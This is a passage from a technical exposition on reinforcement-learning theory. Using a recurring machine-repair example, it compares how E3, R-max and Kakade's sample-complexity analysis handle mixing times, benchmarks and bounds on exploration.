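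Leaving those extra factors aside, we can estimate the length of the whole run. Each careless trial takes about 100 steps in B, so the agent needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ steps to learn W, during which it earns about 0.02 per step. It then has to exploit for 8.8 times as long to raise its average to 0.9, for a total of about 1.6 × 10²⁰ steps. The general formula gives 3.2 × 10²², or 200 times as many, because it assumes that each attempt to get back to W takes 1,000 steps instead of 100 and succeeds one time in ten instead of almost always. It also includes exploration to reach B, which the agent doesn't need.

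The bound is also more sensitive to ε than it looks, because T depends on ε. In the repair example, the careful policy's return mixing time is about 100/ε, so the bound grows as 1/ε¹¹, and halving ε multiplies it by about 2,000.

T can also depend on the number of states, N. Riemer and colleagues consider families of MDPs that grow while keeping regions where the optimal policy stays for long periods, such as separate tasks joined by narrow passages. They prove that mixing times in such families grow at least as fast as some power of N. If T grows in proportion to N, the N⁵T⁵ in E3's bound becomes N¹⁰, which is still polynomial but too large to be practical for all but small problems.

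Kearns and Singh write that they made "no serious attempt to minimize these worst-case bounds" and that they aimed to prove polynomial bounds in the simplest way. They expected a practical implementation to do considerably better on natural problems.

### Are T steps unavoidable?

In their abstract, Kearns and Singh write that the mixing time of the optimal policy is a lower bound on the number of actions needed to approach the optimal return. Riemer and colleagues cite them for the claim that this mixing time limits the learning speed of any algorithm. In the body of the 2002 paper, Kearns and Singh argue more modestly that, without further assumptions, a learner can't be expected to be much faster than the optimal policy itself.

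That argument concerns the worst starting state. If neither action in W could break the machine, the return mixing time would still be 1,000, but any learner that started in W would earn 1 on every step. T is therefore not a lower bound for every MDP and starting state.

The original repair example gives a better argument for the dependence on T, because the learner can enter the slow state by mistake. A learner that starts in W and can't tell the two actions apart breaks the machine on its first step with probability 1/2. It then loses about 100 steps, and its average reward needs about 1,000 steps to recover to 0.9.

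Jin and Sidford (2021) prove a lower bound for a somewhat different problem, in which the learner has a simulator and every deterministic policy has a standard mixing time of at most t_mix. In *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs*, they show that a learner that fixes its queries in advance needs on the order of t_mix/ε² samples for each state and action in the worst case. In an example of this kind from *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), ordinary actions produce a certain transition with probability 1 − β, the best action produces it with probability 1 − β + εβ, and the process mixes in about 1/β steps.

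The linear dependence comes from the number of trials needed to tell the actions apart. The outcome of one trial has a variance of about β, and the difference to be detected is εβ, so the learner needs about β/(εβ)² = 1/(βε²) trials. With β = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it has to distinguish 0.99 from 0.991, which takes about 10,000 trials.

*Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2023) gives an algorithm that matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The largest standard mixing time in the repair example is 138 steps, so with its four state–action pairs the bound is 4 × 138/0.01, or about 55,000 samples. E3's bound is 3.2 × 10²² steps. The comparison is not quite fair, since E3 has no simulator and has to reach each state by acting, but this doesn't seem to explain a gap of 17 orders of magnitude. In the run above, getting back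 to W took only about 100 steps per trial, so most of the gap comes from the number of trials.

The fifth power of T looks like an artifact of the proof, not a result of the long planning horizon. Jin and Sidford's algorithm solves a discounted problem with an effective horizon of about t_mix/ε steps, roughly the size of a return mixing time when the bias is about as large as t_mix. Later proofs kept the long horizon but bounded the estimation errors more tightly. Some dependence on how slowly the process mixes is still unavoidable in the worst case.

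### When the agent does not know U* or T

E3 uses the benchmark return U* only to decide whether the exploitation plan is good enough. If the agent doesn't know U*, it can compute the exploration plan first and check how likely that plan is to leave the known states. If that probability is at least ε/(2Rmax), the agent explores. If not, the Explore or Exploit Lemma guarantees that the exploitation plan is near-optimal, so the agent follows it.

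Without knowing U*, the agent explores every state it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits at all. An agent that earned 0.95 in its known states could stop exploring at ε = 0.1 if it knew that U* was 1, but without that knowledge it has to rule out a higher return elsewhere. Kearns and Singh suggest a more practical variant in which the agent explores with a probability that falls over time, such as 1/t after t steps, and exploits otherwise. When it explores, it follows a whole plan for reaching an unknown state instead of taking an occasional random action, as is common.

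To avoid needing T as an input, the agent runs the algorithm for T = 1, 2, 3, and so on. If a run with input T takes P(T) steps, all the runs up to T take at most T·P(T) steps, which is still polynomial. Going past the right T does not lower the benchmark, because a larger T only adds policies to the class.

With P(T) proportional to T⁵, the runs up to T = 1,000 take about 167 times as long as the run at T = 1,000 alone, and the agent may earn very little during all of them. Brafman and Tennenholtz, who use the same approach in R-max, allow at most T·Rmax/γ further runs for the agent to bring its average reward within γ of optimal. That is 10,000 runs if Rmax = 1 and γ = 0.1, but about 470 would be enough because later runs are longer. By then the agent has taken roughly 1,700 times as many steps as it needs for the run at T = 1,000.

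Most of this waste is avoidable. If T doubled each time, the runs up to T = 1,024 would take only about 16% more steps than a single run at T = 1,000. Kearns and Singh say that their solution is far from what they would implement, and that each run should reuse what the agent learned about the MDP in earlier runs. Even then, the agent would have to break the machine again, because m_known grows with T and states that were known in one run need more trials in the next.

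Brafman and Tennenholtz point out another difficulty that also applies to E3. The procedure never stops raising T, so T eventually becomes exponential in the true mixing time, and computing a T-step plan then takes exponential time. They don't consider this serious, because it happens only after exponentially many steps, and the agent behaves near-optimally until then. In an MDP, the agent can also probably recognize at some point that its model is accurate enough. The problem seems even less serious for an agent that is mostly exploiting. Value iteration takes time proportional to T, but the plan also lasts T steps, so the computation per step doesn't grow.

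### Later work on unknown mixing times

*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons not to estimate the mixing time and use the estimate as T. Known methods estimate the mixing time of one policy, but a learner needs a bound for all policies. Estimation also takes many samples, because the number needed grows at least as fast as the cube of the mixing time and rises further as the least-visited state becomes rarer.

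The careful policy is an extreme example. In the long run it never visits B, so a learner that watches it run from W will see no breakdowns and learn nothing about the 100 steps a repair takes. A learner could instead estimate the average mixing time over starting states, much as Riemer and colleagues do for returns. But *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) proves lower bounds on the number of observations needed to estimate even that average from a single run, and these bounds nearly match the number the best known methods need.

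Zahavy and colleagues avoid estimating the mixing time by using coupling from the past, a technique that James Propp and David Wilson published in 1996. The learner simulates one copy of the process from every state, starting further and further back in time, until all the copies have merged by time zero. The state they share at time zero is an exact sample from the stationary distribution. This takes on the order of N times the mixing time in expectation, but the learner doesn't need to know the mixing time in advance.

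In a two-state example with a mixing time of 4, Zahavy and colleagues found that simulating for exactly 4 steps still gave a biased estimate of the average reward. Simulating for 30 steps removed most of the bias but wasted samples, and coupling gave a much smaller error for the same number of steps. Coupling needs a simulator that can start in any state, which E3's agent does not have. They also list R-max among the algorithms that need a known bound on the mixing time, which overlooks the option of trying T = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

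With a simulator, the problem is now largely solved. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, take the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimate the model, and compute the best average-reward policy in it. They also change the rewards slightly at random and add a small probability of jumping to a fixed state at each step. The number of samples grows linearly with the mixing time, which matches Jin and Sidford's lower bound up to logarithms, and the learner doesn't need to know the mixing time. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, have since removed the logarithmic dependence on the mixing time and on 1/ε from the upper bound, but their method requires a well-chosen discount factor.

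Much of the recent work on agents that learn from experience as it comes concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters step by step to raise its average reward. Before each adjustment, an earlier method of this kind had to collect runs whose length depended on the mixing time. In *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Patel, Suttle and colleagues (2024) analyze a method that instead draws each run's length at random. Half of the runs have 2 steps, a quarter have 4, an eighth have 8, and so on up to a limit. The method gives the rare long runs more weight, so that on average the estimate is the same as if every run had the maximum length. With a limit of 1,024 steps, the average run has about 10 steps.

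Patel and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the mixing time, but the error in their bound grows with its square root, so a slowly mixing process still slows the agent down. They also assume that every policy visits every state in the long run, which rules out traps.

A guarantee can depend on the mixing time even when the agent doesn't need to know it. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) proves that the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps if the agent knows the mixing time. If it doesn't, the exponent gets worse by a small amount c that the user chooses, and the guarantee holds only for runs longer than about the mixing time to the power 2/c. With c = 0.1 and a mixing time of 138 steps, that is 138²⁰, or about 6 × 10⁴² steps.

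A single run can have a better guarantee if the guarantee is stated in terms of the bias span instead of the mixing time. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) credits Boone and Zhang with a 2024 algorithm whose regret depends on the optimal policy's bias span and which doesn't need to know that span beforehand.

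## How Brafman and Tennenholtz adapt the definition in R-max

E3 computes one plan to exploit and another to explore, then chooses between them. R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz presented at a conference in 2001 and published in full in 2002, computes only one plan. It also works when the agent faces an opponent, and they changed the definition of the ε-return mixing time for that setting.

### A single optimistic plan

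The R-max agent starts with a complete but made-up model of its environment, in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward Rmax and leads to a fictitious state that gives Rmax forever. The agent computes the plan with the highest T-step return in this model and follows it for T steps. Once it has tried an action in a state K1 times, it replaces the made-up transition probabilities for that action and state with the observed frequencies and plans again. Rewards are fixed in this setting, so the agent corrects each one after a single trial.

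R-max's model assigns the maximum reward to everything unknown, whereas E3's model assigns it 0. The best plan in R-max's model is therefore to take untried actions unless the known ones are already about as good. Researchers had long used this kind of optimism as a heuristic, and Brafman and Tennenholtz present their proof as its formal justification.

In the repair example with p = 0.01, an agent that starts in W sees both actions as equally good, because it expects each to earn 1 on every step. If it breaks ties in favor of being careful, it stays in W and earns 1 per step. The tie remains even after it has learned what the careful action does, so it behaves optimally forever without finding out what the careless action does.

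This depends on W's reward being exactly Rmax. If the reward were 0.9 and the agent still treated 1 as possible, it would rank the careless action above the careful one until it had tried the careless action K1 times. Here K1 is in the hundreds of trillions, and each trial breaks the machine.

### Why an opponent rules out E3's choice

A stochastic game is an MDP with a second player. In each state both players choose an action at the same time, and the pair of actions determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. R-max covers zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. The opponent can also represent a part of the environment that one prefers not to model as random, and the agent then plans for that part's worst possible behavior.

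E3's agent has to work out in advance whether an exploration plan is likely to succeed. Suppose it is in a known state that has only one action and gives a reward of 1 per step. At each step an opponent decides whether the agent stays or moves to an unvisited state. The unvisited state also gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but in E3's model it gives none. The exploitation plan earns almost nothing if the opponent moves the agent at once, and the exploration plan fails if the opponent never moves it. Judged by these worst cases, neither plan passes E3's test, even though the agent will either earn 1 per step or reach the unvisited state.

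Brafman and Tennenholtz argue more generally that an agent can't always impose its choice between exploring and exploiting on its opponent, and that an opponent may be able to stop an agent intent on exploring from learning anything. In this example, an R-max agent values both outcomes at 1 and follows a single plan without needing to know beforehand which will happen.

### The new definition

Let U(s, π, ρ, t) be the expected average reward over t steps when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π while the opponent follows policy ρ. The return that π guarantees from s over t steps is the minimum of this over all ρ, and U(s, π) is the long-run limit of that guarantee (the lower limit, if it oscillates). The value of the policy is its value from the worst starting state,

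$$U(\pi)=\min_{s}U(s,\pi).$$

A policy has an ε-return mixing time of at most T if

$$U(s,\pi,\rho,t)>U(\pi)-\varepsilon$$

for every starting state s, every opponent policy ρ and every t ≥ T.

Unlike Kearns and Singh's definition, this one has no absolute value, so a return above the long-run return no longer counts against a policy. A policy that starts well and then declines can therefore count as mixed immediately. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 per step while it works, breaks with probability 0.001 per step, and is never repaired. The only policy is to run it, with a long-run return of 0. At ε = 0.1, this policy's mixing time is 10,000 under Kearns and Singh's definition, because its expected average reward takes that long to fall to 0.1. Under the R-max definition, the mixing time is 1.

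| Policy (ε = 0.1) | Two-sided (E3) | One-sided (R-max) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, p = 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Careless, p = 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Machine that wears out | 10,000 | 1 |
| Alternating rewards of 0 and 1 | 4 | 6 |

The last row reverses the pattern only because the new inequality is strict and the alternating policy's error after five steps is exactly 0.1.

Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the one-sided condition as Kearns and Singh's own and say that they adjust it only to allow for the opponent. *MDPs with Unawareness* (2014) and Brafman and Tennenholtz's *Learning to Coordinate Efficiently* (2011), which covers games in which all players receive the same reward, also attribute it to Kearns and Singh. The misattribution doesn't affect the guarantee, since E3's proof uses only the lower half of the condition. But the two conditions can give very different mixing times, as the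 table shows. The one-sided condition doesn't change the careful policy's mixing time, because that policy's return is too low after a bad start, so the benchmark in the repair example still jumps at T = 1,000.

Taking the worst starting state also matters in multichain MDPs. Kearns and Singh compare the return from each state with the long-run return from that same state, and take the worst state only when they set the benchmark. The R-max definition compares the return from every state with the long-run return from the worst one. Suppose a policy earns 0.5 per step forever from one state. From another, it earns 0.6 per step until, with probability 0.001 per step, it moves to a state where it earns 1 per step forever. At ε = 0.1, its mixing time is about 3,900 under Kearns and Singh's definition. Under the R-max definition it is 1, because the policy earns at least 0.5 from every state on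 the first step. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend the worst-case value by arguing that an agent can only learn to act well in states it can return to.

With an opponent, a policy can have a short mixing time because it guarantees very little. Suppose an opponent controls the repairs in the repair example. If the opponent has to repair the machine with probability at least 0.01 per step, the careful policy has a value of 1 and a mixing time of 1,000. If the opponent can refuse, the careful policy guarantees nothing from B, so its value is 0 and its mixing time is 1, because no return can be more than 0.1 below 0.

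The mixing time also depends only on expected rewards, so in a game with a single state, every policy has a mixing time of 1. But the best policy there often randomizes, and the agent's actual average reward then takes longer to get close to its expected value. If a player wins 1 or 0 on each toss of a fair coin, it needs about 100 rounds before its average is within 0.1 of 0.5 with probability 95%.

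### A benchmark over T steps

Kearns and Singh's benchmark is the best long-run return among the policies that mix in time T. For R-max, Brafman and Tennenholtz instead use the best T-step return among those policies. They don't specify the starting state, which matters because the condition is now one-sided. The worn-out machine has a mixing time of 1 and gives a reward of 1 on its first step. If the benchmark for T = 1 were computed from the working state, it would be 1, and no learner could keep its average reward near 1 after the machine broke.

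The definition works if the benchmark also uses the worst starting state. For a policy with a single stationary distribution, the T-step return from the worst state is never above the long-run return, and the mixing condition ensures that it is less than ε below the long-run return. In the repair example with T = 1,000, the benchmark is then 0.9, the careful policy's return from B, while E3's benchmark is 1.

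### What E3 assumes about reaching every state

In the same discussion, Brafman and Tennenholtz say that their results are mainly interesting for irreducible games, in which every state is reachable from every other no matter which fixed policies the two players follow. For MDPs, they say, this is "precisely the ergodicity property used by Kearns and Singh in their analysis of E3."

In the 2002 E3 paper, Kearns and Singh instead assume that the MDP is unichain. They warn that this doesn't guarantee that every policy eventually visits every state, or even that some policy does so quickly. Their two-state example has an absorbing state, so it isn't irreducible. They then extend the result to multichain MDPs. Brafman and Tennenholtz may have had an earlier version in mind, but the manuscript dated January 1998 already contains the multichain extension. The word "ergodic" seems a more likely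 cause of the discrepancy, since Kearns and Singh use it in a weaker sense than many other authors.

In an irreducible MDP, every fixed policy eventually visits every state, so an agent gathers data on every state whatever it does. Irreducibility therefore rules out the repair example and any other environment in which good behavior can permanently avoid a bad state.

Neither R-max nor its theorem needs irreducibility. But in their paper on coordination, Brafman and Tennenholtz assume it, again citing E3, and call irreducible games "in a sense" the only ones in which results of this type are possible. That claim seems too strong, because a learner can do well in the repair example with p = 0.01, since someone always repairs the machine.

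Wei, Hong and Lu (2017), in *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, assume less. Under the weaker of their two assumptions, the learner always has some way to reach any state within a bounded expected time, whatever the opponent does. They need at least this because an opponent could otherwise trap the learner in a bad state. The best response might be never to enter that state, but a learner that doesn't yet know this will enter it with some probability, and its regret then grows linearly with time.

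### Exploring or exploiting without choosing

The central lemma in the R-max proof replaces E3's Explore or Exploit Lemma. An entry is a state together with one action for each player, and an unknown entry is one the players have tried fewer than K1 times. For any current state, any opponent policy and any α between 0 and 1, at least one of two things is true of the next T steps:

- the agent's expected return is above the benchmark minus α, or
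- the players reach an unknown entry with probability at least α/Rmax.

For the proof, suppose first that the model is exact for every known entry. Rewards in the model are never lower than the real ones, so the plan's expected return there is at least the best real T-step return. The real game differs from the model only on paths that include an unknown entry, and the average reward on such a path is off by at most Rmax. If the probability of those paths is below α/Rmax, the agent's real expected return is less than α below its expected return in the model. An opponent gains nothing by keeping the agent away from unknown entries, because the model is then accurate for everything that happens and the agent earns the return it planned for.

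The agent's estimates are not exact, so the proof also needs a simulation lemma. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that if every transition probability in the model is within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,R_{\max}}$$

of its true value, every T-step return is within ε of its true value. The argument changes the real process into the model one step at a time. Changing the probabilities at a single step alters the path probabilities by at most N times the error above, which is ε/(T·Rmax) in total. After T such changes the total is at most ε/Rmax, and since no path averages more than Rmax per step, the return changes by at most ε.

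In the repair example, with N = 2, T = 1,000, Rmax = 1 and ε = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.00005. In E3's lemma, this quantity is squared, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, ignoring constant factors.

### How many trials

The proof gives half of ε to errors in the model, and sets the number of trials at

$$K_1=\max\left(\left\lceil\left(\frac{4\,N\,T\,R_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\right)^{3}\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil-6\ln^{3}\frac{\delta}{6Nk^{2}}\right\rceil\right)+1.$$

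In the repair example, the first term is 80,000³, or 5.12 × 10¹⁴. The second is about 3,700 with δ = 0.01, so it has no effect. An agent taking a million steps per second would need 16 years to complete the trials of one action in one state, compared with 5,000 years under E3's formula, ignoring that formula's constants.

Most of that number comes from a loose step in the proof. Estimating a probability to within a given error takes a number of trials proportional to the inverse square of the error, times a logarithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz apply the Chernoff bound in a form that requires the inverse cube and makes the chance of failure far smaller than they need. With their accuracy of 0.000025 and the same δ, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound of the same type) gives about 7 billion trials, roughly 75,000 times fewer.

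Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, R-max's expected return is eventually no more than 2ε below the benchmark. The time this takes is polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The 2ε covers a loss of up to ε per step from the approximate model and the α in the lemma, up to ε/2 from bad luck while exploiting, and up to ε/2 from exploring.

This guarantee is weaker than E3's at the same ε, because the T-step benchmark may be almost ε below the long-run return. To guarantee a return of 0.9 in the repair example, R-max needs ε = 1/30, which raises T to 3,000 and K1 to 3.7 × 10¹⁷. The corresponding count for E3 is about 5 × 10²², using E3's constants and the ε/2-return mixing time of 2,000.

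Adding up the steps of a whole run in an MDP as for E3, but with K1 in place of m_known, gives a bound of N⁴T⁴Rmax⁵/ε⁵. Each exponent is one lower than in E3's bound. Because T is about 100/ε in the repair example, halving ε multiplies the bound by about 500, compared with 2,000 for E3.

Wei and colleagues say R-max has a better bound, which grows only as N²T³/ε³, but the 2002 proof doesn't give that. They treat T as comparable to D/ε, where D is the bound on travel time in their weaker assumption. With that substitution, R-max's bound depends on D and ε as D³/ε⁶, and their own algorithm improves this to D/ε³. The repair example fits the comparison, since getting from B to W takes 100 steps on average and T is 1,000 at ε = 0.1. Wei and colleagues also object that R-max needs T in advance, but the agent can try T = 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in E3.

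Brafman and Tennenholtz concede that real environments are likely to have very many states and large mixing times, so a guarantee polynomial in both is unlikely to be useful in practice. Algorithms that exploit structure in the state space might cope with the number of states, but the mixing time could still be high. They see no direct way around this, because they think it comes from the randomness of the environment and not from learning. The 100 steps a repair takes do come from that randomness, but the fourth power of T in the bound comes from their proof.

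## How Kakade states the guarantee without a mixing time

The proofs for E3 and R-max use the mixing time to relate the return over T steps, which the agent plans for, to the long-run return in the benchmark. Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis omits this connection. In chapter 8, Kakade analyzes a slightly modified R-max and writes that notions of mixing "seem irrelevant to the behavior" of E3.

Kearns and Singh ask how long the agent's average reward takes to come close to a benchmark, whereas Kakade asks on how many steps the agent does noticeably worse than it could have done from its current state. He asks only for good behavior over a horizon T shorter than the whole run, because an agent that knows nothing about its MDP can't be expected to achieve the highest total reward over the whole run.

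### Counting bad steps

Kakade divides the run into cycles of T steps. At step t the agent is in state $s_t$ with a history $h_t$ of everything it has seen and done. Let $U^{A}(h_t)$ be the reward that the algorithm A can expect from step t to the end of the current cycle, divided by T. Let $U^{*}(s_t)$ be the highest value that any algorithm could achieve from $s_t$ over the same steps, including one that knows the MDP. Call step t bad if

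$$U^{A}(h_t)<U^{*}(s_t)-\varepsilon.$$

The sample complexity of exploration is the number of bad steps in the whole run.

The sum covers only the steps left in the cycle, but Kakade always divides it by T. With T = 1,000 and rewards of at most 1, an agent with 100 steps left can lose at most 0.1, so at ε = 0.1 the last 100 steps of a cycle are never bad. The cycle needs a fixed end because the agent follows a T-step plan, which has no instructions for later steps. *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls this a sliding-window criterion. The name is a little misleading because the end of the window moves only once per cycle.

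Take the repair example with p = 0.01, T = 100 and ε = 0.1. At the start of a cycle in W, a careful agent expects a return of 1. An agent that is about to be careless once and careful from then on expects only 0.37, so that step is bad. Once the machine has broken, the agent earns nothing for about 100 steps, but these steps are not bad if it will be careful after the repair, because no algorithm could do better from B. (In a trap, too, the comparison is only with the best return still available there.)

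For the same T and ε, E3's benchmark was 0.0099, which an agent could meet by earning nothing, whereas Kakade's criterion requires an expected return of at least 0.9 from W at the start of a cycle. The 1,000 steps the careful policy takes to settle after a bad start no longer matter.

### Why the count does not grow with the run

Kakade takes rewards to lie between 0 and 1. His Theorem 8.3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps is at most

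$$O\!\left(\frac{N^{2}\,k\,T^{3}}{\varepsilon^{3}}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. The limit is the same for a run of a million steps and a run of a trillion.

The proof depends on a lemma that Kakade calls the induced inequalities. Let K be the set of known states in the MDP M. Let $M_K$ be a copy of M in which every state outside K gives a reward of 1 forever. Then for every T-step policy π, every starting state and every point in the cycle,

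$$U_{M_K}(\pi)\;\ge\;U_{M}(\pi)\;\ge\;U_{M_K}(\pi)-\Pr(\pi\text{ leaves }K\text{ before the cycle ends}).$$

This holds for the same reasons as R-max's lemma. A policy's return in $M_K$ is never lower than its return in M, and the two MDPs differ only on paths that leave K.

The R-max agent follows a plan that is optimal in its estimated version of $M_K$. Suppose the estimates are accurate enough that this plan is within ε of optimal in the true $M_K$. The best policy for M earns at least as much in $M_K$ as in M, so the agent's plan falls short of the best policy in M by at most ε plus the plan's probability of leaving K before the cycle ends. If it falls short by more than 2ε, that probability must be greater than ε.

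An action becomes known after m trials. Each time the agent leaves K, it tries an action that is not yet known, which can happen at most N·k·m times. Each cycle with a bad step has at least an ε chance of producing such a trial, so there can be at most N·k·m/ε of these cycles, up to a logarithmic factor. Each cycle has at most T steps, so the number of bad steps is at most N·k·m·T/ε, up to the same factor.

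This argument doesn't involve the length of the run or show when the bad steps occur. An agent might behave well for a billion steps, enter an unfamiliar part of the environment by chance, and only then take most of its allowed bad steps.

The lemma covers every point in the cycle, while the corresponding lemma for R-max in Brafman and Tennenholtz's paper covers only the start of a block. Kakade needs the stronger version because he judges the agent at every step. Using a single plan also helps, because the agent's expected return is then the plan's expected return. E3 instead switches between exploring and exploiting, and Kakade conjectures that a straightforward variant of E3 would have a larger bound in terms of T and ε.

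Kakade's version of R-max also stores its plan and computes a new one only when another state becomes known, so it computes at most about N plans however long it runs.

### Where the exponents come from

Kakade reduces the number of trials m by measuring errors in the model differently. For each state and action, he adds up the errors in all N transition probabilities and requires the total to be at most about ε/T. The errors accumulate over at most T steps, so the T-step return is off by at most about ε.

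Requiring each of the N probabilities to be accurate to within ε/(NT) would take about N²T²/ε² trials. But the error in an estimated probability P after m trials is only about $\sqrt{P/m}$, so small probabilities have small errors. Added over all N next states, these errors come to at most $\sqrt{N/m}$, and this is below ε/T once

$$m\approx\frac{N\,T^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

Substituting this into N·k·m·T/ε gives the theorem's N²kT³/ε³.

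In the repair example with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, m is 2 × 10⁸ before constants and logarithms, compared with 5 × 10¹⁴ in the original R-max proof. The bound on bad steps is 8 × 10¹², which is still far too many for a machine with two states, since that many steps would take three months at a million steps per second.

Theorem 8.3.4 gives a lower bound on the order of N·k·T/ε, again up to a logarithm. In Kakade's example, only one action in each state leads to the rewarding state, with a probability on the order of ε/T per step. Over T steps, this probability is just high enough to make ignoring that action a bad choice. The agent has to try each of the k actions about T/ε times to find the right one, and its steps are bad until it does. From the rewarding state, the agent occasionally moves back to a random other state, which makes the search in each state worthwhile. If the run is long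 enough, the agent eventually has to search in every state.

The upper bound is about m times the lower bound. An MDP has about N²k transition probabilities, so the upper bound is what one would expect if the agent has to learn all of them. Kakade takes the lower bound as a sign that an accurate model may not be necessary, but he leaves open which bound is loose.

In deterministic MDPs the upper and lower bounds match. The agent needs to try each action only once in each state, so with N states and k actions it makes at most N·k discoveries, and each takes at most T steps to reach. It is therefore exactly optimal over the cycle on all but N·k·T steps, which is 500 steps with 10 states, 5 actions and T = 10. The lower bound uses chains of T states in which one unlabeled action moves the agent forward and every other action sends it back to the start.

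### Putting the mixing time back

A result like Kearns and Singh's follows from the bound on bad steps in a few more lines. As in E3's proof, a policy whose ε-return mixing time is at most T has a T-step return of at least its long-run return minus ε from every state. If a cycle starts with a step that isn't bad, the agent's expected return for the cycle is at least the best T-step return from the starting state minus ε, and so at least the policy's long-run return minus 2ε.

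The agent may earn nothing in the remaining cycles. These cycles contain at most as many steps as the bound on bad steps, so they lower the average by at most ε once the run is 1/ε times as long as that bound. The agent therefore comes within about 3ε of the benchmark after N²kT³/ε⁴ steps, compared with N⁵T⁵/ε⁶ for E3, both up to logarithms and with Rmax = 1. Random variation adds a smaller error, which averages out over the cycles.

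Kakade says only that the statement about mixing times follows with "appropriate additional ergodicity assumptions". Like E3's proof, the argument above needs only the lower half of the mixing condition.

*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Kakade with removing the mixing time assumption. His theorem does remove it, but the user now has to choose T. For Kearns and Singh, T was a property of the policies that the agent competes with. In Kakade's theorem, T is an input like ε, and the guarantee holds for any value of T, even a poorly chosen one.

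With the bad tie-break in the repair example and T = 100, the agent is careless only on the last step of each cycle. It is exactly optimal by Kakade's criterion on every step, yet its average reward is 0.37. To be sure of an average reward of 0.9, the user needs T = 1,000, which comes from the repair rate. Kakade says the mixing results give "some reassurance" that planning over a short horizon is sensible. This seems right, but the reassurance depends on how well the user has guessed the mixing time.

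Kakade also claims only that the agent acts near-optimally "from those states it happens to visit", not that it has a good policy for every state. A careful agent that has never left W meets the criterion without knowing anything about B.

### PAC-MDP

Kakade's criterion became the standard one for this kind of analysis, mostly in its discounted form. In that form, the agent's value at step t is its expected discounted reward over the whole future, so there are no cycles. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) calls an algorithm PAC-MDP (probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps is below some polynomial in N, k, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). The algorithm is efficient if its computation per step and its memory are also polynomial.

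The tolerance ε is necessary because no algorithm can be certain which policy is optimal after finite experience, as *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) points out. Strehl and colleagues note that the PAC-MDP definition limits neither when the agent acts badly nor how badly. Mistakes can come at any time, whereas in the older PAC model of learning from examples they all come in a training phase. A mistake that loses far more than ε also counts the same as one that barely exceeds it.

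They also say that the criterion avoids mixing-time arguments, and that regret bounds depend on quantities, such as the mixing time, that may be hard to determine in advance. But a discounted guarantee has the same limitation as a T-step one. Suppose γ = 0.99 in the repair example, and discounted return is scaled so that earning 1 on every step gives 1. An agent that is careless at random on one step in 450 is never more than 0.1 below the best discounted return from its current state, so at ε = 0.1 it has no bad steps. Yet the machine works for only 450 of every 550 steps on average, so the agent's long-run return is 0.82. The downtime doesn't count against the agent because, after each breakdown, its return is compared with the best return from B, which is only 0.50. With γ = 0.999, the same calculation gives a long-run return of 0.89.

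The count of bad steps concerns expected returns, but users may care more about the rewards the agent actually gets. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, Strehl and Littman (2005) define the average loss as the best expected value of the current state minus the discounted reward the agent goes on to collect, averaged over every step of the run. They prove that an algorithm with few bad steps also has a small average loss after polynomially many steps. The long-run conclusion in the repair example stays the same, because the loss is still measured relative to the current state.

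### Better bounds since 2003

Later work has greatly reduced the bounds. Here H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, which takes the place of T, and ε is still measured per step. Many papers instead measure ε in total discounted reward, which can be as large as H, so their formulas have more factors of H. For example, Strehl and colleagues give R-max's bound as N²k/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), which becomes N²kH³/ε³ when ε is measured per step, matching Kakade's bound.

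| Algorithm | Bad steps, up to logarithms | Repair example, H = 1,000, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| R-max | N²kH³/ε³ | 8 × 10¹² |
| Delayed Q-learning | NkH⁴/ε⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Mormax | NkH⁴/ε² | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| UCRL variant (at most two next states per action) | NkH/ε² | 4 × 10⁵ |
| EUBRL | NkH/ε² + N²kH/ε | 5 × 10⁵ |

Delayed Q-learning keeps an estimated value for each action in each state but no model of the transitions. Its bound grows only linearly with N, which supports Kakade's suspicion that the agent doesn't need an accurate model. For a while, algorithms with a model therefore seemed to need more exploration.

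R-max estimates each action's transitions once, so the estimate has to be accurate for any values the states might have later. Mormax, the algorithm in Szita and Szepesvári's *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (2010), keeps collecting fresh batches of trials and replaces an old estimate when a new one lowers the action's value by enough. Each estimate then only has to be accurate for the values in use at the time, which removes a factor of N. The repair example has only two states, so this saving is small there, and the higher power of H outweighs it.

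Szita and Szepesvári also noticed a gap in earlier proofs, which assumed that the agent would eventually complete its m trials of an action. The agent may instead stop visiting a state once it has decided that no good path goes through it. Their version of the estimation lemma allows for an agent that never returns.

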